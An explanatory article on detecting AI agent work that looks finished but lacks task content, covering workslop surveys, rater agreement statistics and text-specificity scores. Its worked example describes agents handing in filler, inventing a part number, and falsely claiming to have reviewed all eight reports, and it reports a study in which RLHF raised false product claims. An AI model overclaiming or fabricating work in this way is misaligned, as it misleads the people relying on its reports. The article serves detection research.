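# Detecting AI agent work that is fluent but has no task-specific content

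## What simulated work is, and four example deliverables

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task on its own, for example by opening files, running searches or executing code. The work it hands in at the end, such as a document, a plan or a piece of software, is its deliverable. People have long judged work partly by its polish, which was a fair shortcut when a clear, well-organised report took an afternoon to write. Polish is now a poor guide because agents write fluent, neatly formatted text by default. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) describes the effect on science, where a hasty study with thin results can read as confidently as a real contribution. In *The Fabricated Front* (2026), Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra use the term "effort opacity" for the same change in offices, where a colleague can no longer infer from a piece of work how much attention or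 labour went into it.

Simulated work is a deliverable that has the form of finished work but lacks the content the task called for. An empty file also lacks that content, but it does little harm beyond the delay because nobody would mistake it for finished work. Whether content is missing depends on the task. Three paragraphs on the value of regular inspections might be exactly what a training leaflet needs but useless in an investigation of a particular breakdown. A reader who doesn't know the task can therefore suspect simulated work but not confirm it.

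### Workslop and the survey behind it

The closest everyday word for simulated work is "workslop". Researchers at BetterUp Labs, part of a workplace coaching company, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab introduced it in the *Harvard Business Review* in September 2025. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* defines it as AI-generated work content that passes for good work but "lacks the substance to meaningfully advance a given task".

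The word comes from "slop", a general insult for AI-generated content. According to *AI Slop*, an undated review of the definitions, the software developer Simon Willison, who spread the term in 2024, used it for content that nobody had asked for, while Merriam-Webster defines it by low quality and large quantity. In *Why Slop Matters*, Kommers and colleagues (2026) list three typical properties: superficial competence, far less effort than the same product would take without AI, and suitability for mass production. An agent's deliverable, however, is something a person asked for, usually once. Low effort is also an unreliable sign, because an agent can read every file it was given and still write nothing useful. That leaves superficial competence as the part of "slop" that matters for agents.

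The researchers surveyed 1,150 full-time desk workers in the United States in August and September 2025. Forty percent reported receiving workslop in the previous month, and respondents estimated that it made up 15.4% of the work they received. The survey defined workslop for respondents without using the word, as Axios reported in *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025). Collins (2025), in *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, reproduces the question, which asked about content "that you believe is AI-generated" and that looks as if it completes a task but is unhelpful, low in quality or apparently low in effort.

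The word "believe" matters because recipients mostly cannot check whether a colleague used AI, and the suspicion alone may lower their opinion of the work. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) reports experiments in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report. They knew whether the employee had used AI but did not judge the quality of the work. They trusted 68% of employees who had not used AI and 24% of those who had. If desk workers react the same way, some of the 40% were objecting to the use of AI rather than to a lack of content. Collins adds that the researchers had no baseline for bad work done without AI and did not ask about good work done with it.

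The published figures are also inconsistent. BetterUp puts the share of employees who admit to sending workslop at 53%, while Axios gives 18% of those who use AI at work, presumably from a different question or cut-off. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI "workslop"* gives the number of respondents as 1,004 in the text and 1,150 in a footnote. The main result has held up better. *Workslop* (Liebscher, Lee, Rapuano and colleagues, 2026) reports that 38% of a representative sample of 962 American desk workers had received workslop and 52.7% had sent some. According to BetterUp's *Workslop*, a page for Canadian managers, the partners had surveyed nearly 2,300 people in three countries by March 2026, and 44% of the Canadian desk workers among them reported receiving it.

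Repeating the survey makes the number steadier but no more objective, because each survey relies on recipients' impressions. BetterUp also sells the coaching it recommends as a cure. The surveys show that many office workers recognise the problem, but they provide no labelled examples for testing a detector and no estimate of how often agents, rather than colleagues using a chatbot, hand in simulated work.

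### Four deliverables for one task

Suppose four agents must each read a plant's eight incident reports and name the part that caused the most downtime. The correct answer is valve V-204, which caused 31 of the 52 hours lost. Each agent hands in one deliverable.

| Deliverable | What the agent wrote | How it compares with the facts |
|---|---|---|
| A | Valve V-204 caused the most downtime: 31 of 52 hours | Correct |
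| B | Several factors contributed; the plant should adopt proactive maintenance | Contains no error and names no part |
| C | Pump P-117 caused the most downtime: 38 of 61 hours | No report mentions P-117, and the total is 52 hours |
| D | Valve V-204 caused the most downtime: 14 of 20 hours; all eight reports reviewed | Right valve, but the agent read three reports |

All four deliverables are tidy, grammatical and about the right length. B is filler, meaning fluent text that would fit many other tasks equally well. It would need no changes if the eight reports came from a different plant. Nothing in B is false. Other parts did account for 21 of the 52 hours, so several factors did contribute, and few engineers object to proactive maintenance.

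C has a part number and a count of hours, so it has high specificity, which is how much exact detail a text gives, whether or not the detail is true. Its proportions are also plausible, since 38 of 61 hours is 62% and the valve's true share is 60%. A reader without the reports has no reason to prefer A over C.

D names the right valve, and its figures for the three reports that the agent read are correct. But those reports cover only 20 of the 52 hours, and a different part could easily have overtaken the valve in the other 32. The agent was lucky, and the plant's manager can't tell, because the deliverable ends with an assurance that the agent reviewed all eight reports. This is a completion claim, an agent's statement that it did a piece of work. It is also an overclaim, a report of work that the agent's trace shows it did not do. The trace is the record of an agent's tool calls, their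 results and its messages, and here it shows that the agent opened only three reports.

### What simulated work is not

Simulated work is different from wrong work, though the two are easy to confuse. A fifth agent might read all eight reports but add up the hours incorrectly, listing 29 hours for V-204 instead of 31. Its deliverable would contain an error, but the agent would have done the work the plant asked for, and a reader could trace the mistake and correct it. C's figures could not have come from even a careless sum of these reports, because they include a pump that none of the reports mentions.

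Real documents can mix the two. Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, cite a A$440,000 report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the federal government. The firm apologised for the report after several AI-generated errors came to light. Those errors do not show whether the rest of the report had substance. An editor who removes every false statement from a document may still be left with something like B.

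Whether an AI wrote the text is a separate question. All four deliverables come from agents, so even a perfect detector of AI writing would give A and B the same result. Shaib et al. (2025) point out in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* that readers can perceive human writing as slop and that some AI writing does not read that way. Workslop is by definition made with AI, so recipients have to tell it apart from ordinary bad work by people, as de Fine Licht (2026) notes in *AI Workslop*. When the work comes from an agent, everyone already knows who produced it, and only its quality is in doubt.

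An agent may also fail and admit it. If it could open only three of the eight files, it might report that limit, say that V-204 leads in those three with 14 of 20 hours, and add that it cannot name the worst part overall. Its findings are the same as D's. The plant still has no answer, but its manager knows that, and knows that five reports remain. This deliverable does not have the form of finished work, so it is not simulated work. A detector that checks only whether the task looks complete would wrongly rank it below D, and using that score to train or select agents would reward D's false assurance.

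Lying requires an intention to deceive, and a deliverable like D is weak evidence of one. De Fine Licht argues that an earnest worker who ran out of time and a free rider who never tried can produce the same hollow document, so workslop is defined by the output and the tool, regardless of motive. The same applies to agents. D's agent may have lost track of which files it had opened, mistaken a list of file names for their contents, or learned in training to write confident closing lines. In each case, the trace contradicts the completion claim, so a detector doesn't need to determine motive, although motive matters to whoever has to repair the agent.

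### Why no single test need catch all three

Deliverable B lacks details, C invents details, and D misstates what the agent did. A checker has to look in a different place to find each fault.

The text of B is enough to raise suspicion, because a program that counts names, numbers and dates would find almost none. The same program would rate C as highly as A, since it would count an invented part number the same as a real one. To catch C, a checker has to compare it with the source material. A search for "P-117" in the eight reports finds nothing. That search can't help with B, which has no part number. D passes this kind of check because V-204 is in the reports and the hours add up for the three that the agent read. To catch the false assurance in D, a checker has to count the opened reports in the trace. For B that count might well be eight, because an agent can read every report and still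 write filler.

Checking a deliverable against the right answer works only in a test, where the designer already has the answer. The plant doesn't have it, or it wouldn't have given the task to an agent. Someone who knows that the answer is V-204, with 31 of 52 hours, can immediately reject B and C. D passes if the checker looks only at the valve's name. If the checker also looks at the hours, D fails, but the error looks like an ordinary miscount and the overclaim goes undiscovered.

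So a detector in real use has to rely on indirect signs, and some of the most obvious ones are useless. De Fine Licht lists the signs people ordinarily use to judge that work is adequate: fluency, structure, relevant terminology and a recognisable format. Generative models produce all of these easily, and all four deliverables could have them.

### How to tell whether a detector works

Precision is the share of flagged deliverables that are simulated work. Recall is the share of simulated work that the detector flags. AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, and guessing gives 0.5. Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings of the same items match, from 1 for identical through 0 for unrelated to −1 for reversed. It suits studies in which people grade on a scale. Chance-corrected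 agreement, usually Cohen's kappa, measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

On the four deliverables, a detector that flags only B has perfect precision and a recall of one third, while one that flags everything has perfect recall and a precision of three quarters. AUROC can mislead in a less obvious way. If a program that scores vagueness gives B the highest score and A, C and D the same lower score, then B ranks above A, and C and D tie with A. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (1 + ½ + ½) / 3, or 0.67. That score is mediocre for a detector of simulated work, but the program is excellent at detecting filler and no better than chance at detecting the other two faults.

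Precision also depends on how common the fault is. Suppose a detector flags 80% of simulated work and 10% of sound work. If 150 of 1,000 deliverables are simulated, it flags 120 of them along with 85 sound ones, so its precision is 59%. If only 20 are simulated, it flags 16 of them along with 98 sound ones, and precision drops to 14%, though recall is still 80%. Precision measured on a test set where half the cases are simulated will therefore be far too high for agents that rarely produce simulated work.

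Kappa is observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement. This correction for chance can be large. Van Nuenen and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.4, label interview transcripts for five kinds of effort opacity, and two people then labelled 50 of the same transcripts without seeing the model's labels. One person matched the model on 83.2% of the 250 judgments and the other on 85.6%, but the kappas were 0.66 and 0.70. A kappa of 0.66 means that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 51% of the judgments, since (0.832 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.506) is 0.66. These pooled figures hide much weaker agreement on provenance, which concerns whether a worker can stand behind a document and explain it. The kappas there were only 0.24 and 0.26, because both people applied a more inclusive threshold than the model did.

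## Collecting human judgments to test a detector against

Precision, recall and AUROC all compare a detector's output with human labels, so mistakes in the labels lower the measured score of even a perfect detector. Suppose half of the texts in a test set are simulated work and a detector classifies every text correctly, but the raters mislabelled a random 30% of the texts. The detector's measured AUROC would be 0.70, and a developer who saw only that figure might discard a working detector. Labels can be even less reliable when raters answer a broad question about empty text.

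### Three editors and the word "slop"

Shaib and colleagues, in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, first asked 19 people from fields such as writing, journalism, linguistics and philosophy to define slop. Nine answers mentioned relevance, seven mentioned factual errors and five mentioned density, meaning the amount of substance for the length. The researchers reduced the answers to seven faults under three themes. The table lists each fault with two measures of how well professional editors later agreed on it. The next part explains these measures, Cohen's kappa and AC1.

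| Theme | Fault | What the editors looked for | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information utility | Density | Many words, little information | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| Information utility | Relevance | Content that does not serve the question or purpose | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Information quality | Factuality | False, invented or misleading statements | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Information quality | Bias | One-sided text, or no point of view where one is needed | 0.15 | 0.73 |
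| Style quality | Structure | Repetition and stock patterns | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Style quality | Coherence | Poor organisation | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Style quality | Tone | Unnatural, wordy or needlessly complex language | 0.01 | 0.24 |

Deliverable B, the filler about proactive maintenance, has density and relevance faults. The invented pump in Deliverable C is a factuality fault. The list has no category for Deliverable D's overclaim, which an editor cannot see in the text.

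Five copy-editors tried the scheme on ten news articles and ten short answers to search queries, then met to agree on what the terms meant. Three of them, each with at least 15 years of experience, then labelled the main set. Human journalists wrote some of the articles in that set, and language models wrote the rest and all of the answers. For each text, an editor first decided whether it was slop overall, then highlighted the bad passages and assigned faults to them. All three editors labelled the same 55 texts so that the researchers could compare their labels.

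The editors hardly agreed on the overall verdict. Kappa for the three pairs was −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11, so one pair agreed less often than chance would predict. They agreed more on where the bad passages were, with overlap scores between 0.64 and 0.80. Those scores are somewhat inflated, because the formula gives a pair a perfect score wherever neither editor highlighted anything, and the pair with 0.80 were the two who highlighted least. Still, *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026) reports a similar pattern in another annotation task, where readers divided texts in the same places but labeled the pieces differently.

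### How low prevalence affects agreement scores

Shaib and colleagues caution that their kappas look poor because the editors labeled only a minority of texts as slop, 36% on average. Rarity does lower kappa, because two raters who almost always answer "no" will usually agree by chance, and kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance. If each rater flags a share π of the texts, that expected agreement is π² + (1 − π)², which approaches 1 as the label becomes rare.

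Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but sets chance agreement at 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of texts that raters flag. This value approaches 0 as the label becomes rare. The two measures are equal when raters flag half of the texts, and they differ more as the share moves away from half.

| Two raters | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Share of one rater's flags that the other also made |
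|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each flags 50% of texts | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 90% |
| Each flags 10% of texts | 90% | 0.44 | 0.88 | 50% |
| Each flags a random 10% | 82% | 0.00 | 0.78 | 10% |

The last row shows the weakness of AC1, which is 0.78 for two raters who flag texts at random. A reader used to kappa would take that for strong agreement. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against judging AC1 by the verbal scale for kappa, on which 0.5 is "moderate" and 0.7 is "substantial". The final column is easier to interpret and worth reporting with either measure.

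Raw agreement between raters is not very informative when the label is rare. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) had people judge whether AI agents' deliverables for freelance projects were good enough for a client to accept. The raters agreed more than 94% of the time, but even the best agent's work was accepted on only 2.5% of projects. Two raters who each accepted a random 2.5% of deliverables would agree 95% of the time, so the 94% figure is almost no evidence that the raters could recognise an acceptable deliverable.

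Low prevalence does not explain the editors' poor agreement on overall verdicts, though, because the label applied to 36% of texts. At that rate, chance agreement is 54% by kappa's formula and 46% by AC1's. AC1 for the three pairs was 0.07, 0.16 and 0.21. These values imply that each pair gave the same verdict on between 50% and 57% of the texts, little better than the 50% expected from coin tosses. On news articles alone, AC1 was higher, from 0.12 to 0.42.

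It is also doubtful that the editors agreed more on density than on relevance. Kappa is 0.17 for both, and only AC1 is higher for density. Much of the gap in AC1 comes from one pair of editors, whose AC1 on density was 0.94 although their kappa was 0.37. Those figures are consistent with both editors marking a density problem in one of the 55 shared texts, only one of the two marking it in three, and neither marking it in the other 51. The pair agreed that density problems were rare, but the third editor found them in nearly half of the texts.

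### What predicted the verdict, and how software did

The more passages the editors highlighted in a text, the more likely they were to call it slop (a correlation of 0.63). Shaib and colleagues then used logistic regression to estimate how much each fault raised the odds that a text would be called slop. All seven faults raised the odds, relevance the most, followed closely by density and tone. In news articles, the significant faults were coherence, tone, density, relevance and bias. In the short answers, factuality and structure were the strongest. The editors also differed. One reacted to density, relevance, factuality and bias, another only to density, and no single fault predicted the third editor's verdicts.

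The same editors highlighted the faults and gave the verdicts, so these results describe what annoyed them. The results do support labeling density and relevance separately from tone when testing a detector of simulated work, because stiff prose may lead people to call an agent's work slop without making it any less useful to the plant.

The researchers next tried to predict the verdict from features that a program can compute, including word lengths, repetition and readability. Grammatical features alone, such as the depth of each sentence's parse tree, did best, with an AUROC of 0.64 ± 0.06 in one type of model and 0.68 ± 0.09 in another. Given those margins of error, the difference is probably noise.

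Language models did worse. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini received the same guide as the editors, but they agreed with the human verdicts about as often as chance would predict, with kappas from −0.01 to 0.03. They called 3% to 8% of texts slop, compared with about 35% for the editors, and found only about a tenth of the texts the editors had labelled as slop. GPT-5's precision was 0.38, barely better than picking texts at random.

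Asking GPT-5 about one fault at a time seemed to work much better, but it still scored lower than a program that flagged every news article would have. GPT-5 marked at least one passage as bad in 80% of the articles, with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.83 against the editors. The editors had marked something in 82% of the articles, so flagging every one would have given a precision of 0.82 and perfect recall. When the researchers compared the highlighted characters, GPT-5's recall was 0.03.

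The three editors agreed with each other about half the time, and no program can match all of them when they disagree, so this result does not show that software cannot detect empty text. Newer models may do better, but the editors' disagreement would limit their scores on these labels too.

### Why another study reports 96% agreement

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) appear to have found the opposite in *Machine Bullshit*. They use "bullshit" as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt did, for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. An LLM judge, o3-mini, labelled AI assistants' replies for four forms of it: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). Empty rhetoric, defined as fluent and persuasive text without substance, is close to filler. People agreed with the judge's labels for empty rhetoric 96% of the time.

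Each of the 300 participants read the definitions, then a conversation together with the judge's verdict and reasoning, and said whether they agreed. A participant who always clicked "agree" would therefore have scored 100%. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the verdict probably swayed the participants. They also ran a larger study in which 1,200 people read the definitions and judged the replies themselves, without seeing the judge's verdict. Ten people rated each combination of conversation and form. Their agreement on empty rhetoric, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa for any number of raters), was 0.18. The judge matched the majority in 70% of cases.

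The alpha of 0.18 is almost the same as the editors' kappa of 0.17 for density, so most of the contradiction between the two papers disappears when both figures describe people who judged independently. Showing definitions first is also not enough to make people agree, because the 1,200 participants had read them and the editors had a longer guide with worked examples.

Empty rhetoric should have been easier to spot in Liang and colleagues' cases than in Shaib and colleagues'. Liang and colleagues used short conversations designed to draw out misleading language, such as a sales assistant pitching a used car with engine misfires. Shaib and colleagues used whole news articles, averaging 871 words, and some came from models told to avoid obvious signs of AI writing. Yet people who judged the conversations without help still disagreed about empty rhetoric.

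The studies also counted agreement differently. Shaib and colleagues compared one editor with another, while Liang and colleagues compared the judge with the majority of ten people. A majority vote is much more reliable than a single rater. By the standard Spearman–Brown formula, ten independent raters with a reliability of 0.18 have a combined reliability of 10 × 0.18 / (1 + 9 × 0.18), or 0.69. The judge also matched people perfectly on cases where at least 80% of them agreed, but nearly everyone found those cases obvious. The 70% rate is only 21 of 30 conversations, so the true rate could be anywhere between about 52% and 83%.

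### Why approval is a bad label

The main finding of *Machine Bullshit* is that a model made unsupported or false claims more often after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards answers people rate highly. Liang and colleagues tested a shopping assistant that had information about the products and was answering a customer who wanted a particular feature. When the information didn't mention the feature, the model Llama-3-8b claimed the product had it 20.9% of the time before this training and 84.5% afterwards. When the information showed that the product lacked the feature, the false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

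Liang and colleagues separately asked the model how likely each feature was and compared those estimates with what it told customers. Their "Bullshit Index" is one minus the absolute correlation between the two, so it is near 1 when a model's claims are unrelated to its own estimates. The index rose by about 0.29 after training, so the model had not simply become confused about the products. They also reported a 39.8% rise in empty rhetoric, but that figure is less reliable than the finding on false claims because it depends on the LLM judge, whereas false claims could be checked against the product information.

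Meanwhile, the share of replies with the top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%. Anyone who labelled these replies by asking "Are you satisfied with this answer?" would have scored the trained model as clearly better. D would also score well on this question, because its closing assurance is what the plant's manager wants to hear. Llama-3-8b is small and old, so the effect may well differ in size in today's agents, but the objection to using satisfaction as a label doesn't depend on that size.

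The study also suggests that labels for paltering are more worth paying for than labels for empty rhetoric. Empty rhetoric had no measurable effect on how well customers chose, but paltering clearly harmed their choices before the training and did nearly twice as much harm after it. D would be close to paltering even without its last line, because "14 of 20 hours" is true of three reports but misleading about eight.

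### A procedure for labelling deliverables

**Narrow questions are better than broad ones.** "Is this slop?" combines at least seven judgments, and each rater weighs them differently. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) had experts grade AI answers about the news using detailed written standards for source quality and neutrality. Agreement between two experts, again measured by alpha, ranged from 0.69 to 0.83. Using experts and using detailed standards probably both helped, but the study can't separate their effects. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026) uses two questions that would also suit agents' work: whether an author could act on a reviewer's comment, and whether the comment refers to a specific part of the paper. A small model trained on such ratings agreed with human scores at 0.51 and 0.53 on weighted kappa, which gives credit for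 near misses.

For the plant's task, the questions could be:

- Which part does the deliverable name as the worst? (B names none.)
- Which sentences would still fit if the reports came from another plant? (All of B's.)
- Which figures can you find in the eight reports or calculate from them? (None of C's.)
- Which reports did the agent open? (D's agent opened three.)

Raters should judge one criterion at a time, in short sessions. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), a small study, found that its three evaluators confused criteria such as relevance and correctness, and relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser.

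Narrow questions can miss a failure that nobody anticipated. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed checklists for each project and found that a deliverable could satisfy the checklist and still fall short of professional standards. They instead asked raters whether a reasonable client would accept the work, and required a written justification. This is a good question to ask last, after the rater has looked at the evidence.

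Highlighted passages show a developer what a rater objected to, but they need a different measure of agreement because kappa requires a fixed set of items and raters can highlight any stretch of text. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) gives partial credit for overlap. If one rater highlights 40 characters inside another's 100, all of the first rater's text overlaps but only 40% of the second's does. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of these two proportions, 0.57. The paper calculates F1 with and without the fault labels to distinguish disagreement about the label from disagreement about the place. It uses a separate score, 1 / (1 + n), for texts where one or both raters highlighted nothing. Here n is the total number of highlights, so the score is 1 when neither rater highlighted anything.

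Much disagreement over spans is trivial. *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing* (2026) gives examples in which annotators noticed the same unsupported claim but highlighted different lengths of text. Having raters mark whole sentences avoids this and makes kappa usable again, because all raters judge the same fixed set of sentences.

**Raters should know the task.** They need the incident reports to tell A from C, and the trace to judge D. Mazeika and colleagues gave their raters the client's brief, the input files and a professional's finished version of the same project. By contrast, *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) let visitors to a website choose the sloppier of two texts, and the votes were too noisy to confirm or contradict its ranking of models. The older votes were also no longer linked to the exact texts, so the researchers couldn't find out why they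 were noisy.

Paid crowdworkers add another risk because many of them use AI themselves. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* cites an estimate that 33% to 46% of crowdworkers used language models for writing tasks. A qualification test, like the one Kasner and colleagues used, removes careless raters but may not catch those who use AI. Two engineers from the plant are probably a better use of the budget than twenty crowdworkers. They should label independently and without seeing an LLM judge's verdict, since the judge has its own biases. A pilot round could sensibly follow Goldfarb and colleagues, who had a senior expert settle disagreements and treated repeated ones as a sign that the labeling guide was unclear.

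**Developers can add bad cases by degrading sound deliverables**, as experiments with degraded peer reviews do. This takes far less work than finding bad cases, and the labels are certain without any rater. To measure a recall of about 80% to within five percentage points, a developer needs roughly 250 bad cases. If 2% of an agent's deliverables are simulated work, finding that many means labelling about 12,500 deliverables.

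Replacing the specifics in A with vague phrases produces filler, as when "valve V-204" becomes "a key component" and "31 of 52 hours" becomes "a significant share". Submitting a good report on a different plant's incidents tests whether a detector recognizes work from another task. Adding "all eight reports reviewed" to the honest report of an agent that opened only three produces D.

Constructed test cases have to contain the fault the detector is meant to find. *Science or Slop?* (2026) pairs AI-generated papers with human ones on the same research problem, so its labels are certain, but they record who wrote a paper and not whether it has any content. A detector might also learn to recognise the editing used to construct the cases. The test set therefore needs controls, such as versions of A reworded to the same extent without removing a fact. Constructed cases may still be cruder than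 what agents produce on their own, so a developer should report results on them separately from results on real deliverables that the engineers labelled.

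## Scoring the text for specificity and information density

The detectors that need the least compute score only a deliverable's text. They don't use the task, the incident reports or the trace, so they can process thousands of documents quickly. Most of these scores predate AI agents. Researchers developed them to search document collections, study how people read and make chatbots less dull. They measure specificity or something close to it, but don't check whether the details are true.

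### Word rarity

The simplest score assumes that rare words carry more detail than common ones. It uses inverse document frequency (IDF), which the information scientist Karen Spärck Jones proposed in 1972 for document search. The formula is

idf(w) = ln(N / n)

where N is the number of texts in a reference collection and n is the number that contain the word w. The texts can be whole documents or single sentences.

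Suppose a collection holds one million sentences and 2,000 of them contain "maintenance". The IDF of "maintenance" is ln(500), or 6.2. If "V-204" appears in just one sentence, its IDF is ln(1,000,000), or 13.8. This difference separates Deliverable A, the correct answer, from Deliverable B, the filler. But the invented "P-117" in Deliverable C also scores 13.8 if one sentence in the collection mentions a pump with that number. If no sentence does, the formula divides by zero. A common fix is to treat the word as if it had appeared once, which gives the top score to any made-up part number and to misspellings such as "maintenence".

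A program also has to combine the scores of individual words into one score for the text. An average falls with every "the" and "of". A maximum depends on a single word, so B's maximum could equal A's if B's agent had put an unusual plant name in the title.

Rarity is a better sign of specificity for place names than for ordinary nouns. In *Can Language Models Be Specific?*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2022) collected pairs of correct answers in which one is more specific, such as "Ontario" and "Canada" for the location of Toronto. Choosing the rarer word picked the more specific answer 95% of the time for locations and 86% for birthplaces, but only 50% to 53% for occupations, kinds of thing and parts of things, which is close to chance. "Singer" is more specific than "musician", but not reliably rarer. An incident report has many ordinary nouns, so IDF is probably more useful there for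 part numbers than for the rest of the text.

### The share of names and numbers

Filler was a problem in company reports long before AI agents existed. In 2005 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required companies to describe their main risks in their annual reports, and critics soon complained that the descriptions could apply to any company. One SEC reviewer told Eagle Materials, a maker of building materials, that its note on pension assets was "too broad and generic".

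*The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) measures how specific a text is by counting names of people, places and organisations, along with percentages, sums of money, times and dates, and dividing the count by the number of words. "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply" has two such items in nine words, so it scores 0.22. "One of our geographic segments relies heavily on one supplier" has none, so it scores 0.

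To test the measure, the researchers had accounting students rate the specificity of 94 risk sections. The ratings correlated with the entity share at 0.51, which is respectable for such a simple count but leaves most of the variation in the ratings unexplained. Share prices also moved more, up or down, in the three days around the filing of a report with a more specific risk section. This held after controlling for company size, report length and many other factors, which suggests that investors found the details informative. In separate experiments, *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures* found that more specific text made people more willing to invest when it described the causes of a risk and less willing when it described the consequences.

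Hope and colleagues say in a footnote that they assume companies can withhold details but cannot give false ones. This is a reasonable simplification for company filings, because a company that invents a supplier risks legal trouble. The assumption doesn't hold for an AI agent, which can invent details such as pump P-117.

The seven categories also need changing for the plant. They cover people, places and organisations but not part numbers, and a program that looks for clock times may skip "31 of 52 hours", so the original measure could give both A and B a score of zero. A developer can add part numbers and quantities with a few search patterns. With those added, and if the sentences in the first section's table are the complete deliverables, A has three items in ten words, B has none in nine, and C has three in ten.

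### Idea density

Propositional idea density is the number of ideas in a text divided by the number of words. An idea is roughly anything a reader could turn into a yes-or-no question. "The old gray mare has a very large nose" contains five ideas: the mare is old, it is gray, it has a nose, the nose is large, and the nose is very large. The sentence has nine words, so its density is 5/9, or 0.56. Sirts, Piguet and Johnson (2017), in *Idea density for predicting Alzheimer's disease from transcribed speech*, give 6/9 for the same sentence, apparently because "the mare has a nose" takes up two links in their grammatical analysis.

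CPIDR and DEPID are programs that estimate the number of ideas in a text from its grammar. CPIDR, the older one, counts verbs, adjectives, adverbs, prepositions and coordinating conjunctions, then applies 37 correction rules. DEPID, written by Sirts and colleagues, counts certain grammatical links between words. On example sentences from two manuals, the programs' counts had rank correlations of 0.795 and 0.839 with counts made by hand. These figures probably overstate how well both programs measure idea density, the number of ideas per word, which a detector needs. Long sentences contain more ideas by any method of counting, so sentence length alone would make the counts correlate.

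*Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* treats high idea density as a sign that a text is informative, but a study by Sirts and colleagues gives a reason to doubt this. People with Alzheimer's disease often speak fluently and grammatically but say little. Clinicians call this "empty speech", and it is about the closest human equivalent to filler. When patients and healthy people described the same picture, the patients had the higher idea density, 0.518 against 0.491 measured with CPIDR and 0.371 against 0.356 with DEPID.

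This happened because the programs count verbs, adjectives and prepositions as ideas, even in an empty sentence such as "They're doing more things on the outside". Sirts and colleagues first removed repeated ideas, and the gap between the groups nearly vanished. They then stopped counting "and", sentences about "I" or "you", and sentences that a specificity predictor had scored as extremely vague. The patients scored lower only after all these changes, 0.168 against 0.194. The researchers found the corrections by studying the same recordings, so the final gap may be smaller on new ones. Removing repeats also worked on a second set of recordings, in which people talked about their own lives, and it is probably the safest correction to copy.

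The plant's deliverables have the same problem. The table below uses the basic CPIDR word classes without the 37 rules, and assumes that "proactive" is B's rarest word and appears in 500 of the million sentences.

| Deliverable | Highest IDF | Share of names and numbers | Simple idea density |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 13.8 | 3/10 = 0.30 | 3/10 = 0.30 |
| B (filler) | 7.6 | 0/9 = 0 | 5/9 = 0.56 |
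| C (invented) | 13.8 | 3/10 = 0.30 | 3/10 = 0.30 |
| D (overclaim) | 13.8 | 4/14 = 0.29 | 4/14 = 0.29 |

The filler scores highest on idea density because the measure counts "several", "contributed", "should", "adopt" and "proactive", but not part numbers or hours. D's four names and numbers include the "eight" in "all eight reports reviewed", so a false assurance is counted as detail.

### Token entropy

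A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is at that point:

H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w)

The sum covers all possible next tokens. H is 2 bits if the model assigns a probability of 1/4 to each of four tokens, and 0 if it assigns a probability of 1 to a single token.

*Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* computes entropy with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and summarises each document by the mean and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). It treats a high mean as a sign of low information density and a high coefficient as a sign of unevenly spread information, either of which can indicate slop.

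The direction of the first sign is debatable. Filler could well have a low mean entropy because stock phrases are easy to predict, and a text full of exact figures could have a high one. A developer should check the direction on labelled deliverables before using the score, especially since automatic text features were poor predictors of the editors' verdicts on slop.

Entropy also has a limitation that labelled data can't fix. It is calculated from the model's predictions before the next token appears, so its value after the word "Valve" is the same whether the agent writes the right number or a wrong one next. Surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability of the token that did appear, does depend on what the agent writes. But GPT-2 wasn't trained on the plant's reports, so its surprisal for P-117 need not be higher than for V-204.

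### SpeciTeller

A developer can train a program on sentences that people have labelled as general or specific, instead of choosing one feature. The best-known example is SpeciTeller, which Li and Nenkova built for news text and described in *Fast and Accurate Prediction of Sentence Specificity* (2015). It rates a sentence from 0 (general) to 1 (specific). On the University of Pennsylvania's page for the tool, a sentence saying that evidence of cheating in exams had surfaced "in several states" scores 0.05. Another sentence about cheating, which mentions California's education department and erasures at 40 schools, scores 0.90.

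SpeciTeller combines two classifiers. One uses properties that a program can count or look up:

- sentence length, average word length, and the numbers, capitals and symbols per word
- the share of very common words, and the number of connecting words such as "because"
- the share of opinionated words, and ratings of how familiar and easy to picture the words are
- the lowest, highest and average IDF

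The other classifier represents each sentence by the kinds of words in it, using word groups and word vectors that other researchers derived from large text collections.

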